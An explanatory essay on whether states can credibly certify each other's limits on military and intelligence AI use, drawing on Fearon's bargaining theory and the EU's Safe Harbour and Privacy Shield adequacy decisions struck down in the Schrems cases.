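# Can states credibly assure each other about limits on their own AI use?

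## How one state certifies another's limits

A government may declare limits on how its armed forces or intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI), for instance that no system selects a person for attack without a human decision. A state gives an assurance when it tells another state that it keeps such a limit and will continue to do so. In certification, which goes further, one jurisdiction formally finds that another's limits are good enough to rely on. This matters in practice to allies that exchange intelligence and data. Suppose a state sends an ally intercepted telephone records on condition that nobody runs them through software that nominates targets. The state loses control of the records once it has sent them, and it cannot watch the ally's analysts at work. It has to decide beforehand what evidence would justify sending the records and what it will do if the ally later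 breaks the condition.

The longest record of one jurisdiction certifying another's limits on secret state activity concerns personal data. Since 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has found three times that the United States protects Europeans' data well enough for companies to send it there. Since 2013 the dispute over these findings has centred on what American intelligence agencies may do with the data. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), annulled the first finding, Safe Harbour, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Propp (2024), in *Who's a national security risk?*, describes a steady pattern in which European governments object to American surveillance, Washington answers with assurances, and the resulting arrangements prove legally unstable while the data keeps moving. The EU designed this procedure for personal data,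 so its lessons apply to military AI only by analogy, and the analogy is closer at some points than at others.

### Hidden information and later change

The state that sent the telephone records does not know whether the ally is keeping the condition now, or whether it will keep it after an election or once a war has begun. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the other unanswered.

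The political scientist James Fearon separated these problems in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked why rational states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. He found two convincing answers. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which both states prefer some bargain to war, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon also allowed that some disputed issues cannot be divided, but Powell (2006) argued that those cases are commitment problems too.

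Fearon's model of private information shows why a state has little reason to believe a bare assurance. State B first makes an announcement. State A then decides how much of a disputed good to seize, without knowing how bad B would find a war, and B gives way or fights. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, A makes the same demand whatever B says (leaving aside cases in which A picks its demand at random). B would always say whatever led A to take least, so A learns nothing about B from the announcement. German leaders reasoned much like this in July 1914. In Fearon's account, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's envoy on 21 July that his government would not accept threats or military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had dismissed such protests as "blustering" three days earlier.

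A statement is informative when an insincere state would be unwilling to accept the consequences of making it. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and exposing leaders to political punishment at home if their words prove false. He also grants that reputation can give some weight to statements without such consequences when states deal with each other repeatedly in similar situations, as allies normally do. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a state that secretly breaks its limit has as much reason to claim it is complying as a state that keeps it, but admitting an inspector would harm the violator much more. Military secrecy limits which of these signals states can use, because some disclosures would spoil the capability they describe.

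Commitment problems survive complete honesty. In Fearon's model of them, A has a probability p₁ of winning a war today and a higher probability p₂ from the next period onwards, and both states know these figures. Settlements exist that both would prefer to war if they could fix them for good. But A cannot bind itself to moderate demands once it has grown stronger, and B can foresee this. B therefore does better to attack at once whenever

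δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the states give to the next period relative to the present one. Put roughly, B attacks if its coming loss of power is large compared with what a war would cost it. Nobody in the model has lied or misjudged anyone.

Similarly, a state may sincerely promise in peacetime to limit its use of AI, then find under attack that dropping the limit is worth more than an ally's goodwill. Elections extend the problem beyond Fearon's argument, because a new government may want something different from its predecessor, whereas he assumes in this part of the article that motives never change and that states understand each other's motives perfectly.

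### Law, practice and capability

A certifier also has to choose whether to examine law, practice or capability. Law is the most accessible, and includes the statutes, presidential orders and published rules that set out who may do what. Practice is what officials do under those rules. Capability is what their systems can technically do, whatever the rules permit. In the case of the telephone records, the ally's law might forbid automated target nomination, and its analysts might or might not obey. Its software might lack the function, or might have it switched off by a setting that an administrator can change in an afternoon.

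Evidence about a state's rules, practice and capability addresses different concerns. Even sound laws give an outsider little information about whether analysts obey them, so hidden information is mainly a problem of practice. Capability matters more for later change, because a government can repeal a rule overnight but needs time to build a system it does not have.

EU law covers the first two objects. The CJEU's *Schrems* judgment (2015) requires the Commission to assess both the content of a foreign country's rules and "the practice designed to ensure compliance with those rules". That phrase suggests audits, supervision and penalties more than a count of what an agency collected last year, although the court added that the safeguards must prove effective in practice. The test does not require proof that an agency is technically unable to break a rule.

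The Commission knows least about how foreign security agencies behave in practice. Brookings' *The Court of Justice of the European Union in Schrems II* points out that this conduct is harder to assess than legislation and arguably should matter most. It questions how much the Commission knows about the way the services of Israel, Japan or Argentina collect and share EU data. Its author was hardly neutral, having been an expert witness for Facebook, a party to the case. But the objection is sound, because the Commission has no right to inspect a foreign intelligence service and depends heavily on published law and on what the foreign government chooses to tell it.

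### From assessment to annulment

The EU certifies a foreign country through an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that the country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The Commission begins with the country's legal order. Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lists what it must consider, and the CJEU (2020) set out the list in its Privacy Shield judgment. The list covers the rule of law and human rights, legislation on defence and national security, public authorities' access to data, and how the country implements all of this. The Commission must also consider whether the country has an independent supervisory authority, binding international commitments and effective redress, meaning that an affected person can complain and obtain a binding decision.

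Adoption then takes four steps, according to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page. The Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (a body of the national regulators) gives a non-binding opinion, representatives of the member states approve the text, and the Commission adopts it. The European Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission at any time to amend or withdraw a decision that exceeds the Commission's powers. Once a decision is in force, a company in the EU may send data to the country as it would to another member state. This considerable commercial benefit gives the foreign government a reason to accept scrutiny.

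The Commission must then check whether the finding still holds. The GDPR requires a review at least every four years, and the CJEU also requires one whenever evidence raises doubt about the finding. In practice, reviews can take longer. The Commission adopted its decision on South Korea in December 2021 and published the report on its first periodic review in July 2026, four years and seven months later, which is long enough for a government to change.

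Individuals provide the other check by challenging adequacy decisions. An adequacy decision binds every member state and its regulators, who may not rule that the country is inadequate while the decision stands. But the Court of Justice held that a national data protection authority must still examine, with due diligence, a complaint from anyone whose data has been or could be transferred. If the authority rejects the complaint, the complainant can go to a national court. If it finds the complaint well founded, the authority must be able to go to court itself. A national court that shares the doubts refers the question to the Court of Justice, which alone can declare the decision invalid. A complainant may also try to challenge the decision directly in the General Court, the EU court below the Court of Justice, and can appeal from there.

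Schrems's complaint shows how this works when the conduct is secret. In June 2013 he asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook sending his data to the United States, relying on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the National Security Agency (NSA). The regulator refused, partly because there was no evidence that the NSA had looked at his data. The case still reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in October 2015 without requiring him to prove that anyone had spied on him. The adequacy decision remained in force for the 27 months between the complaint and the ruling.

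The court has power only over the Commission's decision and cannot give orders to the NSA. The sanction for a failed assurance is the loss of an easy route for data, and even that is partial because companies can use contractual safeguards instead. Propp points out that data still travels to Russia and China under such safeguards, though neither country has an adequacy decision or is likely to get one. In principle, however, the contracts must meet the same fundamental rights standard.

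The separation of roles between Commission and court matters because the Commission has a stake in the outcome. *EU adequacy assessments* (2025), an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, examined successful and unsuccessful assessments and concluded that trade considerations had historically led the Commission to approve countries that fell short of EU standards. It found that the criteria are now stricter but still applied inconsistently. Brookings likewise attributes the clashes over the United States to the Commission weighing trade and diplomacy while the judges consider only whether protection meets the EU's standard. A state that certified an ally's AI limits would have the same motive to approve them, and in most cases no court could correct its decision.

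### Essential equivalence and the Charter

EU legislation used the word "adequate" without defining it, and the CJEU supplied a definition in 2015. A foreign country's methods may differ from the EU's, but its domestic law or international commitments must in fact ensure protection that is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Otherwise companies could escape EU rules by moving data abroad for processing. The court also said it would review the Commission's adequacy decisions strictly, given how many people's rights were at stake, and would take account of events after their adoption. An assurance that was sound when the Commission accepted it can therefore fail later.

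The content of the standard comes from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. Article 7 protects private life and Article 8 protects personal data. A law that interferes with these rights must set clear and precise rules about its scope, include minimum safeguards against abuse, and go no further than is strictly necessary. A law exceeds that limit if it lets the state store everyone's transferred data without distinguishing between people or setting an objective criterion for later access. Generalised access to the content of communications damages the "essence" of the right to private life, and under EU law no security purpose can justify that. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a tribunal. A system that gives people no legal means of seeing, correcting or erasing data about them damages the essence of that right too.

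American critics complain of a double standard. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, but in 2020 the CJEU held that this exception applies only to member states and that the GDPR still covers data transfers to foreign countries. Brookings argues that the EU therefore makes demands of foreign governments that it "does not, and could not, make" of its own members' agencies. The charge is somewhat overstated, because the court took its strict-necessity standard from a 2014 judgment that struck down the EU's own law on retaining telephone and internet records. It still matters diplomatically, because a government is likely to resist limits on its secret services if the governments asking for them need not accept the same ones.

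### The American rules under examination

Most of the transatlantic argument concerns three instruments. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without individual warrants. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence issue annual certifications naming categories of foreign intelligence, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves these programmes but not the individual targets. The CJEU recorded the Irish High Court's account of two such programmes. Under PRISM, internet companies hand the NSA all communications to and from a "selector", an identifier such as an email address. Under UPSTREAM, the operators of the internet's main cables and switches let the NSA copy and filter the traffic passing through them.

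Executive Order 12333 is the presidential order governing intelligence collection outside the surveillance statutes. The Irish High Court found that it allows the NSA to tap cables on the Atlantic seabed and take data on its way to the United States, before the statute applies, and that no court oversees this activity.

In January 2014, after the Snowden disclosures, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which set limits on electronic surveillance that also protected foreigners. It required collection to be "as tailored as feasible" but still permitted bulk collection where agencies could not use an identifier to focus on a specific target. When the Commission approved Privacy Shield, it was reassured that PPD-28 bound the agencies and remained in effect when the administration changed. However, the next president can still replace a directive of this kind.

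### Where the comparison with AI holds

Military and intelligence AI is hard to certify for the same reasons surveillance is. The conduct is secret, and outsiders mostly see the rules, not how they are applied. The people affected are largely foreigners, who have no vote in the state concerned and often no standing in its courts. The assurance comes from an executive that can rewrite many of its own rules. The case law also links the two directly, since the CJEU stated in 2015 that the need for safeguards is all the greater where data undergoes automatic processing.

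The comparison is weak on enforcement. Data protection law gives an individual a right, a regulator that must examine the complaint and a court that can annul the certificate. Someone whom an ally's software has wrongly put on a target list has no comparable remedy and may never learn of the listing. EU judges could also rule on data exports because a company sending data from Ireland is acting under EU law. They have no such basis when an intelligence service hands files to an ally, because the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states. The telephone records in the opening example would therefore leave an EU country without any adequacy decision.

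## Safe Harbour and its national security exception

When the Commission first assessed the United States, the country had no general privacy law, only state laws and federal rules for particular sectors. The two sides settled on a scheme that individual companies could join. *The oracle at Luxembourg* (Kerry, 2021) describes how the Commission and the US Commerce Department filled the gaps in American law with principles that reflected EU rules. The department issued these principles on 21 July 2000. Five days later, in its *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (the directive was the GDPR's predecessor), the Commission found that they ensured adequate protection.

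### A promise from companies

The principles resembled ordinary consumer protection. A company had to tell people why it collected their data and what kinds of outside firms would receive it. People could opt out of this sharing, and the company needed their explicit consent before sharing sensitive information, such as medical conditions or political opinions.

To join, a company declared publicly that it followed the principles, and one of its officers sent the Commerce Department a letter describing its privacy policy and how people could complain. It had to repeat this self-certification every year, as the European Commission noted in 2013. The department's public list had 3,246 companies that September. Enforcement relied on American consumer protection law, which let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then independent of the president, act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A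 company that promised to follow the principles and then ignored them risked a case for deception.

Under the decision, a company counted as meeting the conditions from the day it notified the department, and nobody had to inspect it first. McGarr (2015), in *Do Facebook and the USA violate EU data protection law?*, records a barrister for the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland calling this "simply a decision to cease looking". McGarr was one of the group's solicitors and the notes are unofficial, but the Commission's own review gives the remark some support, reporting in 2013 that a significant number of certified companies did not fully comply.

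These weaknesses all mattered less than a short paragraph near the start of the principles, which allowed companies to depart from them "to the extent necessary" to meet national security, public interest or law enforcement requirements. A further exception covered American statutes, regulations and court rulings that conflicted with the principles or explicitly authorised a departure. A memorandum annexed to the decision confirmed that companies must obey American law when it imposed a conflicting duty, whether or not they had joined Safe Harbour. An internet company could therefore hand Europeans' messages to the NSA under Section 702 and remain on the Safe Harbour list.

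The words "to the extent necessary" did not limit surveillance, because the principles applied only to companies and no intelligence agency had agreed to keep its demands within what was necessary. The FTC could not check whether the agencies did so, because it had no authority over surveillance programmes. The United States had undertaken only to keep the list and to give priority to complaints that European governments referred to the FTC. It had given no assurance about what its intelligence agencies would do with the data, so the Commission had nothing to certify on that point.

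By analogy, a military AI certificate could have the same gap. The ally that wants the telephone records might show that its software supplier's terms of use forbid automated target nomination. But if national law lets the defence ministry override those terms, they are evidence only of the supplier's intentions and don't show what the ministry will do.

### The complaint about Facebook

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 showed that the exception was a practical problem as well as a drafting one. In November 2013, the Commission observed that every company in the PRISM programme appeared to be Safe Harbour certified, which made the scheme "one of the conduits" through which American intelligence agencies gained access to European data.

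Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had used Facebook since 2008. His contract was with Facebook's Irish subsidiary, which sent users' data to its American parent, so he complained to the Irish Data Protection Commissioner on 25 June 2013. He argued that American law and practice gave the data no real protection against the state, but did not accuse Facebook of breaking the Safe Harbour principles.

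The Commissioner replied that there was "nothing for this Office to investigate" because Facebook had joined Safe Harbour, which provided for access by American law enforcement (Darcy, 2015, *Battling for the Rights to Privacy and Data Protection*). The Commissioner was thus using the exception Schrems had complained about as a reason to reject his complaint. Before Schrems complained, the Commissioner had raised PRISM with Facebook's Irish subsidiary and accepted its answer that it had proper procedures for handling security agencies' requests.

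Schrems took the refusal to the Irish High Court, where Justice Gerard Hogan accepted the Snowden disclosures as accurate. Hogan thought the agencies' surveillance had "undoubtedly saved many lives". But the American surveillance court sat in secret and heard only the government, which he said made independent assessment of its orders "all but impossible". In *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2014), Hogan concluded that Irish law alone would have required an investigation. However, EU law took precedence, and the Commissioner had strictly followed the Safe Harbour decision. Hogan therefore asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's finding still bound a national regulator absolutely. Nobody had formally challenged the finding itself, and according to McGarr, Hogan had declined a request from Digital Rights Ireland to refer the question of its validity as well.

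The Commission then defended Safe Harbour while conceding most of the case against it. In its *Observations écrites* (2014), the written submission to the Court of Justice, it accepted that the principles had very probably been violated, because indiscriminate surveillance on this scale went beyond the national security exception, and that the FTC could do nothing about it. It nevertheless argued that the Irish regulator had no power to pursue the complaint. The Safe Harbour decision let a regulator suspend transfers on its own assessment only if, among other things, they created an imminent risk of grave harm to the people concerned. The Commission argued that Schrems had described a general problem and had not shown such a risk to himself.

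The Commission's lawyers said that general problems were for the Commission to resolve, and that it was negotiating with Washington. It had made thirteen recommendations in November 2013, two of them about state access. It asked companies to disclose how far American law let public authorities collect the data, and it asked the United States to use the national security exception only where strictly necessary and proportionate. The talks were still under way when the Court of Justice held its hearing in March 2015. IAPP's *Safe Harbor under fire* reported that the Commission's counsel could not confirm there that Safe Harbour gave adequate protection. Yves Bot, the Advocate General, who would give the judges an independent opinion before they ruled, asked what a worried user could do in the meantime. Counsel answered, "You might consider closing your Facebook account," according to The Irish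 Times' *Austrian student's 'case of great principle'*.

### The reasoning in Schrems I

In its judgment of 6 October 2015, known as Schrems I, the Court of Justice first held that the Irish authority had to be able to check whether sending data from Ireland to the United States was lawful. The authority had no jurisdiction over what happened to the data in the United States, but sending it was itself an act of processing in Ireland. The power to check transfers and the duty to examine complaints came from the directive and the Charter, and the Commission could not remove either through a decision that itself depended on the directive. The court struck down the restrictive conditions for suspending transfers on the same ground, since the Commission had no competence to impose them.

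Only the Court of Justice could annul the Commission's finding, a rule that keeps EU law the same in every member state. Hogan had not asked it to do so, but the judges observed that he seemed to share Schrems's doubts about Safe Harbour, so they examined its validity to give him a full answer.

The directive let the Commission approve a country only if that country "ensures" adequate protection through its domestic law or international commitments. The judges did not object in principle to companies certifying themselves, provided that effective supervision detected and punished violations in practice. They objected that American public authorities did not have to follow the principles, and that national security requirements took priority over them without limitation. Yet the Commission had made no finding that American rules limited the state's interference with Europeans' rights, and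 had not identified any effective legal protection against it. The FTC and the private dispute bodies dealt only with companies' compliance, so nobody could use them to contest state surveillance.

The Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection through its laws or international commitments. The Court of Justice invalidated the Commission's adequacy finding because of this omission alone, "without there being any need to examine the content of the safe harbour principles". The rest of the decision depended on the invalid articles, so the Court invalidated the whole decision.

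This reasoning required little evidence about surveillance. The judges relied mainly on the text of the decision and its annexes, and added that two Commission communications published on 27 November 2013 supported their analysis. The Commission had warned in them that American authorities might process transferred data beyond what national security strictly required, and had reported that people had no administrative or judicial means of seeing, correcting or erasing data that the surveillance programmes held on them. The court's paraphrase of the warning was slightly firmer, since the Commission had written that such processing "may" occur and the judgment records a finding that the authorities "were able to" do it.

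The communications were damaging chiefly because the Commission had written them. It had concluded that Safe Harbour's current implementation "cannot be maintained" but kept the scheme in force, noting that revoking it would hurt the companies that used it. A court has good reason to intervene when a certifier publishes doubts about a scheme but leaves its certification unchanged.

The judges made no finding of their own about how PRISM worked or how many Europeans it affected. The judgment's descriptions of indiscriminate surveillance come from the Irish High Court's findings. Its passages on generalised access to communications set out what EU law requires, and therefore what level of protection the Commission would have had to find in the United States. They do not identify any American statute as inadequate. Courthouse News remarked at the time that the opinion "danced around the elephant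 in the room", meaning Snowden's revelations.

The judgment's operative conclusion concerns what the Commission failed to establish, but later readers have often treated those passages as a verdict on the United States. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's court, presents them as an answer to whether American protection was essentially equivalent to the EU's. The passages encourage this reading because their example is a law that allowed storage of all data sent from the EU to the United States.

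### Whether the United States had a hearing

Eight member states, the European Parliament, the Commission and the EU's own data protection supervisor submitted observations to the Court of Justice. Neither the United States nor Facebook is listed among them. The American government made its case in public instead. Bot advised the court on 23 September 2015 that Safe Harbour was invalid, and five days later the US mission to the EU said that his opinion rested on "numerous inaccurate assertions" (The Register, 2015). The mission denied that the United States engaged in indiscriminate surveillance of anyone. It said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *US blasts EU criticism of Safe Harbour* that PRISM was "targeted against particular valid foreign intelligence targets" and followed publicly disclosed controls. It also complained that Bot had done no fact-finding, according to TechRaptor's *US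 claims NSA does not abuse data sharing deal*.

Kerry later made a similar criticism of the judgment, calling it in effect a hypothetical opinion based on "bare allegations derived from news stories" that no party had appeared to contradict. His point about the lack of contradiction is fair, because the United States had to rely on the Commission to defend the certificate, and the Commission agreed with Schrems about the surveillance. The mission also had a reasonable point about PRISM, since collection through chosen selectors is hard to call indiscriminate, though the word fits UPSTREAM's filtering of cable traffic better.

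The existence of the programmes was not in doubt, although their breadth was, so the phrase "bare allegations" goes too far. A joint EU–US working group had examined the programmes in 2013, and American officials had confirmed to it that Section 702 was the legal basis for both PRISM and the interception of internet traffic in transit. The European Commission also relied on documents that the American authorities had declassified.

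The more important reply is that the outcome did not depend on how broad the programmes were. Kerry acknowledges that the judges did not find that American legislation was that broad, and that they faulted the Commission for failing to investigate and rule out the possibility. Even if American officials had testified and proved every claim in the mission's statement, the Commission's 2000 decision would still have contained no finding on limits or remedies. Their evidence might have mattered in another way, because the court also considers events after a decision. The United States could have pointed to PPD-28, Obama's 2014 directive, which the judgment never mentions. But it was the Commission's job to assess such a safeguard and give reasons for relying on it, and it had not amended its decision to do so.

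Because the burden was on the certifier, the judges could rule on a secret activity without access to secrets. They only had to read the certificate and check whether the Commission had examined the state's power to override the promises. The same check would work on a certificate for military AI, where outsiders are even less able to see what a system does. But the check is modest, because a certifier can satisfy it by writing a fuller decision. The Commission did that for Privacy Shield in 2016, after obtaining detailed American submissions on surveillance law and practice, and a second lawsuit then tested whether its findings were right.

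## Privacy Shield and the evidence heard in Ireland

The Commission adopted Privacy Shield on 12 July 2016, nine months after the Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbour. American companies still joined by certifying themselves to the Commerce Department. They could still depart from the scheme's principles "to the extent necessary" for national security, public interest or law enforcement, the same wording Safe Harbour had used in 2000. But this time the Commission examined what American agencies could do under that exception, and the American government gave its answers in writing.

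### Letters from American officials

The Commission attached these answers to its decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union later quoted from them in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, set out the limits on surveillance, and the Justice Department set out those on law enforcement. On 7 July 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to the European Commissioner for Justice to announce a new complaints official, the Privacy Shield Ombudsperson. The American government was to publish all these documents in the Federal Register, its official gazette.

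The letters supplied the assurance from the state that Safe Harbour had lacked. Officials had signed them and anyone could read them, so a false statement risked embarrassment if someone leaked documents as Snowden had. On Fearon's reasoning, that risk gives a promise some weight, but not much. The letters were not a treaty, and the main penalty for breaking them was the possible loss of the adequacy decision, which would hurt American companies more than the agencies whose conduct was in question. The ODNI addressed its letter of 21 June 2016 to the Commerce Department and the International Trade Administration rather than to a European institution, so formally one part of the American government was informing another.

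The Commission relied heavily on PPD-28, Obama's 2014 directive on surveillance. It noted that the agencies had turned the directive into rules for daily operations, and concluded that the directive's principles, though not phrased in legal terms, captured "the essence of the principles of necessity and proportionality". That reading was generous, because an instruction to make collection "as tailored as feasible" lets an agency collect broadly whenever narrower collection is impractical, even when a test of strict necessity could forbid the collection altogether.

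The Commission acknowledged a gap in the redress available under American law. Foreigners could sue over some kinds of unlawful surveillance, but they had no remedy for surveillance under at least some of the agencies' legal powers, including Executive Order 12333. Even where a remedy existed, American courts would hear only claimants with "standing", which means roughly that the surveillance has harmed them or is about to. People can rarely show this when the surveillance is secret. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 on this ground, because Amnesty International and its fellow claimants could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications.

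The American government created the Ombudsperson to fill this gap. Kerry gave the role to a State Department official of under-secretary rank who already served under PPD-28 as the contact point for foreign governments with concerns about surveillance. Europeans could complain without proving that an agency had looked at their data. The Ombudsperson would work with existing oversight bodies, and if one of them found a breach, the agency would have to correct it. Complainants would learn only that the agencies had either followed the rules or remedied any breach, not which of these had happened or whether they had been under surveillance.

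On this basis the Commission found that any interference with Europeans' rights would be limited to what was strictly necessary, and that people had effective legal protection against it. The judges had annulled Safe Harbour because the Commission had made no such finding. In the next case they would have to decide whether the finding was correct.

### A complaint about contracts

The case that brought down Privacy Shield started as a dispute about contracts. After Schrems I, the Irish High Court sent Schrems's complaint back to the regulator for investigation. Facebook then explained that it transferred much of its European data under standard contractual clauses rather than Safe Harbour. In these clauses, which the Commission drafts, the European exporter and the foreign importer promise each other to protect the data, and the people whose data is transferred can enforce many of the promises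 in court. Schrems resubmitted his complaint in December 2015, arguing that the clauses could not justify the transfers either.

The Irish Data Protection Commission gives its own account of what followed in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Litigation concerning Standard Contractual Clauses ('SCCs')*. In May 2016 the commissioner, Helen Dixon, provisionally agreed with Schrems that Europeans had no adequate legal remedy in the United States if its security agencies misused their data, and that the clauses did not supply one because they gave people rights only against the two companies that signed them. Schrems I required a regulator with such doubts to take them to a national court, and she did so on 31 May, six weeks before the European Commission adopted Privacy Shield. She named Facebook's Irish subsidiary and Schrems as defendants so that both could argue the case, which they did,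 but she sought no order against either.

### Proving surveillance law in Dublin

Justice Caroline Costello heard the case over 21 days in February and March 2017. Irish courts treat foreign law as a matter of fact, so the parties had to prove the content of American surveillance law through expert witnesses.

Five experts gave oral evidence. Schrems called Ashley Gorski, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. The regulator called Neil Richards, a law professor, and Andrew Serwin, a privacy lawyer in private practice. Facebook called two more professors, Stephen Vladeck and Peter Swire. Swire had sat on the panel that Obama appointed to review surveillance after the Snowden disclosures.

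Ten organisations applied to join as friends of the court, who assist the judge without being parties to the dispute. The High Court admitted four: the American government, two software and technology industry associations, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. The American government could therefore make legal submissions in a foreign court about its own surveillance, which it had not done in Schrems I. But the parties, rather than the American government, called all five experts.

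The experts worked from published material: the statutes and presidential orders, declassified opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and reports by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the Oversight Board), an American agency that reviews counter-terrorism and surveillance programmes. The Oversight Board's members can see classified files, and its 2014 report on Section 702 explained in detail how PRISM and UPSTREAM worked.

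These sources made the evidence stronger than in the previous case. In 2014 Justice Hogan had accepted leaked documents as accurate, whereas Costello had descriptions that American institutions had published themselves. The evidence was still much better on law than on practice. Outsiders can learn from a declassified opinion what a judge approved and sometimes what an agency did wrong, but only in matters that the government has released. The five experts were there to explain American law, not to report what the NSA was collecting at the time, and anyone who knew would have had to keep it secret.

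Costello delivered a 152-page judgment on 3 October 2017. According to the Court of Justice's later summary, she found that UPSTREAM let the NSA see the content of communications as well as metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. The agency used it to acquire messages that mentioned a selector as well as those sent to or from it. No statute governed activities under Executive Order 12333, and only PPD-28 limited what the agencies did with foreigners' communications. She concluded that the United States processed personal data on a mass scale without protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

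She was just as critical of the remedies. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, is the most important basis for challenging unlawful surveillance, and she found that it did not apply to EU citizens. Standing was excessively difficult to establish. Nobody could bring a case about what the NSA did under Executive Order 12333. In her view, the Ombudsperson was not a tribunal and could not make up for these shortcomings.

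Some of the facts changed while the case was under way. Between the hearing and the judgment, the parties sent Costello updates on new case law and other developments. In April 2017, a month after the hearing ended, the NSA announced that it would stop collecting messages that mentioned a selector but were not sent to or from it. Yet the summary of UPSTREAM in the Court of Justice's 2020 judgment still includes them. A trial fixes the evidence at a particular date, which is a weakness when the conduct in question can change within weeks. An update to military software could make an expert report obsolete before the judge reads it.

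At later hearings, Facebook and the American government told Costello that her judgment contained errors. In April 2018 she altered eleven paragraphs, and on the same day she told the parties which eleven questions she would refer to the Court of Justice. There was no such opportunity for correction in Schrems I, where the judges accepted Hogan's account of American surveillance as it stood.

### Facts and their characterisation

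Facebook appealed to Ireland's Supreme Court, arguing that some of Costello's findings on American law were wrong or misleadingly incomplete. At a three-day hearing in January 2019, reported in Computer Weekly's *Facebook US government does not engage in mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, its counsel told the judges that she had failed to consider evidence from a former director of compliance. The regulator's counsel replied that the experts had hardly disagreed about what American law was. He called it "a nonsense" to suggest that Costello had overlooked Privacy Shield, which he said she had spent five weeks scrutinising. A colleague added that Facebook was mostly objecting to the way she had presented her findings.

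The Supreme Court of Ireland dismissed Facebook's appeal in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd* on 31 May 2019. Chief Justice Frank Clarke held that nobody could appeal against the High Court's decision to consult the Court of Justice or against the wording of its questions. The Supreme Court could overturn a finding of fact that the evidence did not support, but Clarke concluded that each of Facebook's remaining complaints was really about the "proper characterisation of underlying facts". He therefore left every finding in place.

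Two experts can agree that under UPSTREAM, telecommunications companies let the NSA copy and filter internet traffic, and that selectors determine what the agency acquires. One may still call this targeted surveillance because of what the NSA acquires, while the other may call it mass processing because of what the NSA filters. The GDPR's definition of processing gives some support to the second description, since it covers retrieving and consulting data as well as storing it. But the choice is between legal categories, so more evidence about the cables would not settle it.

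Clarke observed that Irish courts treat American law as a matter of fact, but that the Court of Justice might not adopt the High Court's characterisation of it, according to Irish Legal News' *Facebook loses appeal against decision to refer data protection case to CJEU*.

Disputes over military AI could easily take the same form. Suppose inspectors establish that an ally's software ranks possible targets and that an officer approves each one in about twenty seconds. The two governments might accept every detail and still disagree about whether a human made the decision. A certificate that promises a "human decision" should therefore define the term through facts that someone can check, such as what information the officer sees and how often officers reject a recommendation.

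### The reasoning in Schrems II

Fifteen judges of the Court of Justice heard the case on 9 July 2019. Lawyers for the American government spoke at the hearing, as they had before both Irish courts. Cameron Kerry had complained that nobody was there to contradict the allegations in the first case, but that complaint no longer applied.

In December 2019, Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe advised the judges to uphold the contractual clauses. He thought it premature to rule on Privacy Shield, because the High Court had not directly asked whether it was valid. The Data Protection Commission notes that he still set out his doubts about it over some forty pages.

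Facebook had argued that Privacy Shield, the Commission's favourable finding on the United States, also bound regulators when companies transferred data under contractual clauses. The Irish High Court seemed unsure that the finding was right. The Court of Justice therefore examined the finding's validity, as it had with Safe Harbour, to give the High Court a full answer. It annulled Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020.

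The judges began with the limits on collection. EU law requires any law that permits interference with privacy to define for itself how far the interference may go. The Commission's own decision recorded that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does not check individual targets under Section 702. The judges concluded from this that the statute set no limits on the power to run surveillance programmes and gave no guarantees to foreigners the agencies might target.

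The first half of that conclusion is too sweeping. According to the same passage of the Commission's decision, the surveillance court must check that obtaining foreign intelligence is "a significant purpose" of the collection. This limits the purpose of a programme but does little to protect a particular foreigner from being selected, so a narrower form of the judges' objection still holds.

The judges then considered whether PPD-28 made up for what the statute lacked. In reply to a question from the court, the American government accepted that the directive "does not grant data subjects actionable rights before the courts". The case file showed that Executive Order 12333 did not grant such rights either. An agency that ignored PPD-28 would be disobeying the president, and its superiors could discipline it, but the person whose messages it had read could not sue. The GDPR requires the Commission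 to consider whether people have "effective and enforceable" rights, and the judges held that Privacy Shield could not ensure equivalent protection without them.

The evidence on bulk collection came from the ODNI, which acknowledged in its letter that PPD-28 permitted it. The judges noted that under Executive Order 12333 this could include data on its way to the United States, and that no court reviewed the access. They held that the rules did not define the scope of such collection clearly and precisely enough, so the programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary.

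The judges did not need to decide whether American surveillance was "mass" surveillance, a description Facebook had contested in Ireland. They ruled on proportionality alone and expressly left aside whether the programmes met the other conditions for restricting a right, including respect for its essence. They also did not find that any agency had broken PPD-28. Privacy Shield would have been struck down even if every agency had fully complied, because the court examined what the law allowed and who could enforce it.

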